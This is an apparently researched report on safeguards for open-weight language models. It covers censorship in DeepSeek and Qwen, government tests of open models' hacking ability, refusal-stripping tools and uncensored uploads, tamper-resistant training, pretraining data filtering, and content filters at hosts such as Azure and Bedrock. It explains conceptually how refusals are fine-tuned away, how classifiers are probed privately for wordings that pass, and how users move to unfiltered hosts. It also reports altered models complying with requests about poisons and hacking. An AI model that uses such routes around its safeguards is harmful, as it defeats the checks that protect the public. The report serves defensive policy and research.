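| DeepSeek-R1 | Outside DeepSeek's chat service | 2,880 questions on 96 topics | Model censored all the questions on 66 topics |
| QwQ-32B | Downloaded weights | 10,030 prompts that R1 censors | Model clearly refused 13 prompts |

The two DeepSeek-V3 rows are the nearest thing to a comparison with and without the developer's filter, but one percentage can't meaningfully be subtracted from the other because the prompts differ, and the first figure counts blocks by the service while the second counts answers by the model. The QwQ result is closer to a direct comparison because it uses the same model in both settings, but the researchers give no figure for the web version.

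The newsletter Interconnected put the same questions to each model in several settings. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen 2.5 answered without hesitation on the writer's laptop, and the newsletter described them as "neutered in the cloud". But it asked only two questions, once each, and laptops often run smaller or compressed versions of a model. The size of the version matters, since the six small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts. Many people who reported that "R1" was uncensored on their own computers were probably using one of these models, which have different weights from R1.

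One result conflicts with the evidence on R1. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asked several models 100 China-related questions and measured how far each model's answers departed from the others'. R1 stood out in every category, but the copy hosted by Amazon did not. If a filter or hidden instructions on one of the services caused the difference, the result would fit the general argument, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that R1 censors heavily outside DeepSeek's service. The two studies also measured different things, and settings may have differed between hosts. Until someone runs the same prompts through both copies with matching settings, the 2025 study is better evidence about R1's training because it used far more prompts and defined censorship clearly.

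The form of an answer can also help show whether censorship comes from training or from a filter on the server. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics and found that the reasoning contained many more of the relevant keywords in nearly every case. This selective omission points to training, because a filter that deletes whole messages can't write a milder one. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that nine open-weight Chinese models steered their answers towards the official account far more often than they refused, which also points to training. However, the study had to exclude several Qwen models accessed through an API because they returned so many errors, which suggests an extra filter on the server.

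Downloading the weights removes the filter completely but leaves the effects of training in place. Those effects can also be changed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that independent groups have changed R1's political behaviour without training a new model from scratch.

### What government testers met in open models

The gap matters more for cyberattacks than for politics. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured the capabilities of two unguarded open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

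The narrow test had 70 tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. A technically minded person with little security experience could complete 18 of them, and 8 required an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task. The broader test was a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model attempted it ten times.

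On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. The lag of four to seven months comes from these results. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

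The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

UK AISI describes the testing as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, usually in reverse engineering, but this did not hold up the evaluation. The testers ran the models through providers other than the developers, with no classifier in place, so the only safeguards left were those in the weights.

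The lag is fairly uncertain. The simulated network has no defenders, and attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute made little effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April 2026.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by the end of the month. The British and American institutes examined it together before the weights were due. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on 41 tasks about exploiting flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed all the steps in one of ten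 runs.

The most capable closed American models were still well ahead of K3. They reached step 28.5 on average and gained the ability to run arbitrary code on about 20 of the 41 browser tasks, while K3 never gained it on any. But K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting either kind of attack. Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’*, reports that the weights were released on July 30, after which no fix to Moonshot's service could affect people running their own copies.

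The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A customer who wants to attack a network with the model that reached step 28.5 must therefore get past its classifiers first. The alternative is an open model that reached step 17 and has no classifiers. Open models trail closed ones by months in ability, but they may already be level or ahead in what an attacker can readily use.

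The lag still gives defenders with access to the best closed models a few months to find and repair flaws before attackers can use similar abilities without a classifier blocking them.

### Why developers publish classifiers anyway

Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have all released safety classifiers that anyone can download, but anyone running an open model can leave them out. Meta's Llama Guard labels prompts and answers by category of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies text according to a written policy that the operator supplies, so a school and a hospital can use it with different rules. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family includes the streaming classifier compared with StreamGuard earlier.

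The checks are useful because most operators don't want their models to do harm. A company that builds a homework helper on an open model has good reason to stop it from giving a teenager advice on self-harm, but probably lacks the data and staff to train a good classifier. The company controls the serving process, so its pupils are in the same position as the users of a closed model. UK AISI gives three uses for such safeguards: preventing accidents, stopping unsophisticated misuse, and providing parts that other developers can build into products.

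Open weights also allow an operator to add probes, which customers of a closed model can't run.

The worry is that a published classifier gives attackers something to practise on. Someone with a copy of the classifier can test rewordings in private for as long as they like, with no account to lose. In the previous section's example, a ban after 20 attempts kept the attacker's chance of success to about 2%. After 10,000 private attempts at the same odds of 0.001 each, the chance of having found at least one wording that passes is

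1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

The attacker can then take that wording to any service that uses the same classifier with the same threshold.

Rando and colleagues argue that developers should nevertheless publish and document their safeguards fully, so that other people can find the faults and help fix them. Stable Diffusion's developers had obscured what their checker looked for, but outsiders reconstructed it. The secrecy mainly hurt honest operators, who couldn't tell that the checker ignored violence and couldn't easily improve it.

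This reply is convincing for a classifier that ships with an open model, because attackers already have a copy and can leave it out rather than fool it. It is weaker for a classifier on a company's own servers, which outsiders can't inspect. The worry that attackers will practice on a public copy therefore applies mostly to hosted services that use a public classifier unchanged. Such a service can reduce the risk by training the classifier further on its own data, choosing its own thresholds and adding a second, private check. Relying on an unmodified public classifier alone seems unwise for the most dangerous subjects.

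### Licences and default settings

A developer that can't enforce a check could still use the licence to require operators to keep the classifier on or to forbid harmful uses. The course thread's warning about a breach shows that some people take such terms seriously. A company with customers, lawyers and a reputation has reason to comply. A licence can also give the developer grounds to act against a business that openly sells a version with the classifier removed.

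But a licence only works if the developer can find out who broke it, and Casper and colleagues stress how hard it is to track where open models go and what people do with them. A copy on a private machine sends no data back to the developer. People planning a serious crime are also unlikely to worry about breaching a contract. Licences therefore mainly influence operators who were likely to behave well anyway, though they may lead a firm to keep a classifier it would otherwise have dropped to save money.

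Default settings need no enforcement. If the standard software runs the classifier unless someone turns it off, people who are careless, busy or unaware of the issue will have it on. In May 2024, a developer with the username rickstaa added Stable Diffusion's old checker to a program for generating images. *feat(text-to-image): integrate NSFW safety checker* (rickstaa, 2024) first made the check optional and then switched it on by default. The checker notified users when an image was flagged, so even the default left the decision about the image to someone else.

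How much a default achieves depends on who keeps it:

share of harmful requests stopped = share that pass through the classifier × share of those that it catches

A well-built closed service runs its classifier on nearly all requests, but people who run downloaded weights can turn the classifier off. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests it checks, but only 20% of harmful requests come from people who left it on. It then stops 19% of all harmful requests. Improving its catch rate to 99% would raise this to 19.8%, whereas persuading enough people to keep it on that it checks 40% of harmful requests would raise it to 38%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that developers of open models should put considerable effort into making the classifier fast and limiting false alarms, so that people have little reason to remove it.

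The averages don't show that defaults help most with common, moderate harms and least with the rare catastrophic ones that Anthropic's classifiers were built to prevent. A default may well stop someone who asks for something dangerous on impulse or doesn't know that the setting exists, but it will not stop a group that spends months preparing an attack.

### What people gain from running their own copy

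People who run open weights can leave out a classifier because they control the model, and that control is also what makes open weights valuable. UK AISI's tests document the risk, but it also lists several benefits. An organisation can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its work and pay only for computation. No provider can change or withdraw the model, whereas customers of Fable 5 lost it overnight in June 2026. A hospital with confidential records or a laboratory that needs to repeat an experiment in five years has good reason to want this control. Stanford HAI adds that openness can matter more to users than a small advantage in performance, for example where computing resources are scarce.

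Open weights also benefit safety research, because outsiders can examine a model's activations, try to remove its safeguards and publish what they find without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues cite the release of R1, which let independent researchers study a model close to the best available. Researchers could also test R1 without DeepSeek's filter, and they showed that much of its censorship came from training. They could not have separated the effects of the filter and the training so clearly in a closed model.

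Users also have good reason to reject some filters. DeepSeek's service blocked the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese every time the researchers asked it. A student who runs the weights at home escapes that filter the same way a malware author escapes a cyber classifier. No technical measure could allow the first and prevent the second unless somebody decided which filters are legitimate.

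Whether the benefits justify publishing a model depends on what it can do. If the model adds little to what attackers already have, the case for release is strong, and the missing classifier adds almost no risk. If it could give real help with a biological weapon, the developer has to judge it as though it had no external checks, because some users will run it without them. The developer has to do this before release, while it still holds the only copy of the weights.

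## Safeguards trained into the weights

A developer that gives up control of the serving process still controls the training, which shapes every downloaded copy of the model. Training can affect whether the model refuses dangerous requests, how hard those refusals are to remove, and whether the model has the knowledge needed to answer. Refusals alone give little protection once the weights are public, because people can remove them within minutes. Attempts to make refusals harder to remove have mostly failed under independent testing. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up better, although the evidence comes from small models and narrow subjects.

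### Refusals

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token in a vast collection of text. Developers later train the model to refuse dangerous requests, either by showing it such requests paired with refusals or by having it write several answers and rewarding the ones that decline. This training shifts the weights until a refusal is by far the most likely response to such a request. It only has to change which response the model gives, so most of what the model would need for a full answer is still in the weights file. This is true even if the probability of a full answer falls from 90% to 0.1%, when the model may appear to have lost the knowledge.

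*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety training is often a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b fit this view. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model written questions about biological threats on which human experts score about 20%. The model scored zero because it refused them all. Further training reduced refusals of unsafe prompts to nearly 0% while preserving the model's general abilities. A version that OpenAI also trained in biology and web browsing scored higher than the experts.

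People with far fewer resources than OpenAI can also remove refusals. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Financial Times used a freely available tool to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer. Google's Gemma 3 gave dangerous answers in related tests, and Google called the problem a known challenge for all open models.

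Most people who want a model without refusals don't need the tool, because someone else has already used it and uploaded the result. The tool's creator told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models that…*). These numbers are not good measures of misuse. One person can download a model many times, and the tag count includes weak or barely altered models but misses those whose uploaders chose a different label.

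The capability of the altered models matters more than their number. Uploaders now advertise versions of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are among the most capable open models. One uploader claims that its GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, and in early October it took down a GLM-5.3 version that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking. Other altered versions remain, and it is unclear whether the policy prohibits them, because a model that refuses nothing isn't necessarily designed for crime. The toolmaker says that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine".

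GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards before anyone altered it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer. According to Stokel-Walker, when they removed the model's refusals, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

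Refusal training is still worth doing on an open model because, like a classifier that is on by default, it protects people who want the protection.

### Training a model to resist change

If further training can remove a refusal, perhaps the developer can prepare the weights so that such training works badly. Tamper-resistant training tries to do this by rehearsing the attack. The developer copies the model, trains the copy as an attacker might, and measures how much harmful help the copy now gives. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process many times. In simplified form, it looks for weights θ that minimise

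R(θ) + λ · H(attack(θ))

R is the model's loss on ordinary tasks, attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and H measures how harmful that model is. λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer will give up for resistance to attack.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method of this kind, called TAR, and described it as the first to withstand the rigorous attacks used in its evaluation. The developer has to choose the simulated attacks in advance, but a real attacker can try others and train for longer. Casper and colleagues noticed that developers often report that their defences hold for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that when other researchers attack the same kinds of defences, the best last several hundred.

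*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) compared 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences, under the same conditions. Each model went through nine kinds of tampering. Seven were hostile, and the other two imitated a company training a model on its own harmless data. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 settings. A grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

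An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search would reward attacks that ruin the model. One Qwen model fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the search maximised harmfulness alone. A model in that state may comply with every harmful request but be of little use to a criminal because its answers are poor.

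All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their worst attack. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no added defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.88 and 0.93, so larger models don't seem to resist attacks better. The table shows two of the defended versions of Llama 3 beside the ordinary one.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness after the worst attack | MMLU-Pro before any attack |
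|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL, which separates harmful from harmless activations | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

TAR made the worst attack less effective, but it cut the model's general score by more than half before any attack. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Few people would run such a model when the undefended version is free.

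Hossain and colleagues also show that a defence can look better than it is when it is tested only against a weak attack. Against a deliberately weak attack of at most 64 training steps, a defence called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence setting they tried.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, and fine-tuning services for closed models carry the same risk. Because adapting a model is one of the main reasons for downloading it, tamper-resistant training has to block harmful changes while allowing useful ones, even though both use the same procedure on different data.

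### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before pretraining. A model can't repeat a fact it never learned and can't work out, so an attacker who removes the model's refusals gets less dangerous information from it. The filter is usually a classifier. The developer runs it on its own machines before the weights exist, so nobody who later gets the weights can skip it.

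*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest public tests of filtering pretraining data. The team came from EleutherAI (a nonprofit that trains open models), the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A keyword list flagged every document that contained at least two suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In one version, the team dropped all the flagged documents. In another, a text classifier reviewed some of them, and the team kept those it labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

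The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are mostly harmless in themselves but overlap with what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second format in which the model never sees the options together. In this second format, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on unrelated subjects.

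The team then attacked the filtered models by training them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still resisted substantially, whereas earlier defences added after pretraining failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe this as a more than tenfold improvement. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a leading defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but it did not teach the filtered models any of the missing biology.

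The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. The team acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run 10,000. The data is harder to get than the computing power. The attackers had a ready-made collection of 24,453 relevant documents, and its creators reported spending over $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests. A collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

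### Putting the missing text in the prompt

Filtering the training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such text by itself, so filtering out a fact doesn't protect anyone if the fact is easy to find online.

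In this experiment, though, the abstract made each question trivial even for someone with no biology training. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the abstract can read it without the model's help. The limit is more serious for a stronger model that can combine fifty papers and explain where they disagree, because much of the help then comes from the model's general ability.

Circuit Breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, and models with both safeguards resisted the widest range of attacks, so developers have good reason to use both. But no combination withstood an attacker who first trained the model on the missing subject and then put the relevant text in the prompt.

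### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues studied how dangerous an expert attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers then took the attacker's role and used the company's best training methods to make the model better at biology and hacking.

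In biology, the altered model improved considerably, partly because it stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, it scored one point higher than the company's closed model o3 on one and lower on the others. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that even this version stayed below "High", the level at which the company expects a model to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

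The study contains a disappointing result for data filtering, and it is sometimes taken as evidence that filtering fails. OpenAI cut several biology datasets to about half their size before training gpt-oss. It did not do this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well in biology, so halving those datasets had no visible effect.

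Halving the data is much milder than removing it. If a fact appears in 100 documents, a model trained on 50 of them will probably still learn it. O'Brien's team tried to remove every relevant document and got a very different result. The training data for gpt-oss also went through an older OpenAI filter for weapons-related text, but the comparison with o4-mini provides little evidence of how well that filter worked. Wallace and colleagues list training the model on the documents they had filtered out as a possible way to make it more dangerous, but they did not try it.

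OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss depended on the model's limited abilities, even after expensive training, and not on its refusals, which OpenAI's researchers had removed. This is a sound way to decide on a release, but it only works while the model is limited, and the best open models of late 2026 are far more capable than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues also warn that when each new model is compared with those already available, a series of releases can each add a small risk and together add a large one.

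### Medicine as a stand-in for weapons

Small models learn too little about weapons for researchers to measure whether filtering works, so two studies used medicine instead. The researchers tried to build models with knowledge of biology but not medicine, which is a reasonable stand-in for a developer's task of keeping general biology knowledge while removing only the dangerous part.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. If an article on a city's history includes one paragraph about treating cholera, a document filter has to keep or discard the entire article, while a token filter can hide just that paragraph. At 1.8 billion weights, their token-filtered model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared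 with 1/30 for document filtering.

Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised the worry with the Financial Times that filtering can also leave a model unable to recognise a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford tested a similar concern by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A model seems able to refuse a question if it recognises that the subject is unfamiliar. But the filtered models had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow some filtered topics and refuse the rest.

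Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went a step further and trained against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. After filtering out medical documents, they kept some of them for a special training step. In simplified form, an ordinary step with learning rate η moves the weights so as to predict the kept text better:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(kept text)

After every 50 such steps, one step moves the weights so as to predict medical text worse:

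θ ← θ + cη · ∇L(medical text)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the prediction loss rises fastest, and c, set to 3 or 5, makes the second kind of step larger. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text an attacker then needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Token filtering | DETER |
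|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject, added very little here. DETER required about 20 times as much text as document filtering at the largest model size, and its advantage grew with model size. It also made the largest model somewhat worse at biology questions, though only slightly more than filtering alone did.

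The absolute amounts of text needed to undo these safeguards are less encouraging. An attacker needed only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, to undo document filtering in the largest model. Undoing DETER took about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. O'Brien's filtered models, by contrast, resisted 305 million tokens.

The studies used different measures, which probably explains much of this gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer questions about specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi's DETER models still did worse than the document-filtered ones on medical questions at the end of a longer attack. But the gap is also a reason not to assume that filtering in general has the tenfold advantage found in *Deep Ignorance*. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing document filtering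 took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing unlearning, while undoing the removal of individual tokens took 13 times as many.

The models in these experiments were all much smaller than current open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. In both medical studies, the advantage of the better methods over unlearning grew with model size, which is encouraging. But a very capable model might work out some of the missing facts from everything else it has learned, which a small model would be much less likely to do.

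### A classifier inside the network

A developer might hope to get enforcement back by making the classifier part of the language model. Suppose the network computes a number g between 0 and 1 that estimates how dangerous the conversation is, and then chooses its next token from the mixture

p = (1 − g) · p_answer + g · p_refusal

When g is near 1, the model almost certainly refuses. The download is now a single file, and the standard software runs the check every time. This safeguard would work for anyone who uses the model as supplied.

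An operator who objects to the check could bypass it. The formula is part of the network's published description, and the operator's computer calculates p_answer before mixing in the refusal. The operator can read any number in the calculation, skip any part of it, or retrain the weights that produce g. Moving the check from a separate program into the network changes where the operator has to intervene, but the operator still controls every step.

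The developer could also spread the check throughout the network, so that it shares weights with the model's useful abilities and can't be removed without damaging them. This is a form of tamper-resistant training, and it would have to resist tampering better than the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested.

A safeguard can bind the operator only if the model lacks the ability the safeguard is meant to block, so that removing every check gains the operator little, or if the operator can run the calculation without being able to inspect or change it. Sealed hardware is meant to meet the second condition, and so in principle is program obfuscation, a branch of cryptography that tries to turn a program into a form people can run but not understand. gpt-oss and the other open models described so far don't use obfuscation.

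Even perfect obfuscation would solve only part of the problem, because operators could still search for jailbreaks in private without risking a ban. It would also remove much of the benefit of an open model. Operators could not freely study the model's activations or adapt its weights, so they would have something closer to a closed model that runs on their own machine.

### Biology and hacking

Filtering training data works best when the danger comes from specific facts that few documents contain and few people need, such as some knowledge about making pathogens more dangerous. Earlier research found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text.

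Hacking ability is harder to remove by filtering training data because it depends heavily on general skill. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges, its scores barely moved. Most of its failures had little to do with security, as it managed time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. The improvements that make a model a better programmer would also fix these faults, and no developer will filter out the data that produces those improvements. This may be why Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability fell only modestly when Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from its training data.

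Defenders also need models that can find flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. A filter that removed this skill from open models would take it away from hospitals and small companies that can't join an approved-user programme, while attackers could switch to an older, unfiltered model.

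Filtering hinders biologists less, because a vaccine laboratory that needs the missing knowledge can put the relevant papers in the prompt or train its own copy of the model on them. An attacker can do the same, but finding the right papers and recognising which ones matter is much easier for a laboratory full of virologists. The case for filtering a narrow set of dangerous biological facts from open models is therefore strong, even though the protection is incomplete. A developer worried about hacking has fewer options, and the main one is to delay publishing the weights until defenders have had time to use the model.

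## Mixed cases: hosted open models, closed models on users' devices, and attested hardware

A developer that delays publishing its weights can check every request until release, because it runs the only copies. Who can enforce a check depends on whether the weights are public and who runs the serving process. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | A company runs the serving process | The user runs the serving process |
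|---|---|---|
| Secret weights | Claude Fable 5 on Claude.ai. Only Anthropic can switch the checks off. | Apple's language model on an iPhone. Apple can switch the checks off, and so can anyone who defeats the phone's protections. |
| Public weights | gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock. Amazon controls its own checks, and the customer decides whether to add a filter. | Kimi K3 on a company's own servers. That company can switch off any check. |

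### Hosts of open models

A company that hosts an open model controls the decoding loop, so it can use every check described for closed models. Its customers can't remove these checks, but they can send the same prompts to another host or run the weights themselves.

A host's filter can make a large difference as long as customers keep using the hosted model. AppSOC, which sells AI security testing, tried jailbreaks on the copy of DeepSeek-R1 that Microsoft hosts on Azure. The model failed 37.6% of these tests without Azure's filter and 5% with it, though failure rates in some other critical areas remained very high. Without the filter, the hosted copy did about as badly as copies AppSOC had downloaded from DeepSeek, as expected if the weights are the same.

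Customers can easily switch hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied 29 hosting companies in late 2025 and found that 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model. They mention safety wrappers among the things that vary between hosts, but they measured price, speed and reliability instead. Some customers use routing software, which picks a host for each request. In one comparison, routing cut the cost of using Qwen3-32B by 37.8%. When a customer routes by price, each request may pass through a different filter, or none.

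The number of hosts matters because someone looking for an unfiltered copy needs only one. Suppose each of 24 hosts has a 90% chance of screening for a particular kind of harm, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

0.9²⁴ ≈ 8%

so there is a 92% chance that at least one doesn't. The 90% is invented, but even high standards at most hosts would leave gaps. Competition makes this worse, since a strict filter costs computing time and annoys customers who can easily move.

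Many hosts also run versions of open models that customers have trained further. Fireworks, a large host, says these account for more than 95% of its traffic, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Further training can weaken a model's refusals, so a separate classifier may be the main safeguard left. A text classifier is the practical choice because a probe works with only one version of a model.

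### Who holds the switch on Azure and Bedrock

On Azure, the filter is on by default and blocks anything it rates medium or high. Every customer can make it stricter or loosen it to block only content rated high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn it partly or fully off, and only those with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply. Customers already needed approval in November 2023 (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*).

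The approval rule doesn't cover every safeguard or every model. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can turn off the separate detector for jailbreak attempts, and the approval requirement is tied to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a simple switch for the filter on models that customers reach through the older Azure portal's "serverless" option, where Microsoft manages the machines. Some customers who use open models through the older portal can therefore turn the filter off themselves, whereas turning it off for OpenAI's closed models requires Microsoft's approval.

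Bedrock customers set up their own guardrail filters and choose whether to use them. Since April 2026, a customer's administrators have been able to force a guardrail on every account in their organisation (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*). A bank's security team could require one for all staff, and departments could not remove it.

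A department can add a second guardrail. Both then apply, and where they overlap, the stricter control applies (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026). The bank can restrict its employees this way, but a criminal who opens an account administers it and can leave the guardrail out.

Amazon also monitors Bedrock in ways that customers can't simply turn off, and the rules vary by model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic, and the open gpt-oss models are exempt.

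These differences probably reflect who controls the weights. Anthropic can refuse to supply a host that won't keep records, whereas any host can download gpt-oss without asking OpenAI. A developer that publishes its weights therefore gives up influence over hosts as well as control over private users.

### How much hardware a large open model needs

The largest open models don't fit on ordinary computers, so most people who want to use one need a host. Kimi K3 is a good example. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights. At about 4.25 bits each, like most of gpt-oss-120b's, they take up roughly

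2.8 trillion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 1.5 trillion bytes, or 1.5 TB

This is more than 90 times the memory of a 16 GB laptop. It would fill 19 graphics processors with 80 GB each, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer 288 GB B300 processors has about 2.3 TB, enough to hold the model and users' conversations. Hugging Face lists a Dell server of this type as compatible. At an assumed $6 per processor-hour, renting eight processors costs about $1,150 a day.

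Someone willing to wait for answers can run K3 on less hardware. K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token, or about 55 GB of data. A server that keeps the whole model in ordinary memory and reads it at 500 GB a second could therefore produce at most nine tokens a second. A 500-token answer would take about a minute, and the reasoning that K3 always writes first would take longer.

Software is making this approach more practical. *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that keeps most of a model's expert blocks in ordinary memory and shares the work between graphics processors and the main processor. In tests on three open models with 284 to 753 billion weights, it generated text 1.9 to 15.5 times as fast, on average, as the best existing programs. The largest of the three, GLM-5.2, had nearly matched recent closed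 models in UK AISI's hacking tests.

Models are also getting larger. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs about 145 GiB for its weights, and its successor needs 475 GiB. Zheng and colleagues write that because of these demands, many users reach open models only through commercial services. Hosts therefore handle a large share of the traffic, which they can check. The hardware requirements hold back people who lack money or skill, whatever their intentions, but a group planning a serious attack could afford to rent a server for a week.

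### Where people run open models

Hosts' own figures suggest that they handle a very large share of the traffic. Fireworks claims more than 40 trillion tokens a day, and its competitor Together AI claims more than 400 trillion a month. *Thomson* (2026) describes an organisation that processed 370 billion tokens over several months from April 2026 on open models it runs itself. Fireworks, at its claimed rate, would process that many in about 13 minutes. The organisation still has a reason to keep running its own models, because running GLM-5.2 itself cost 19.7% less than using outside hosts.

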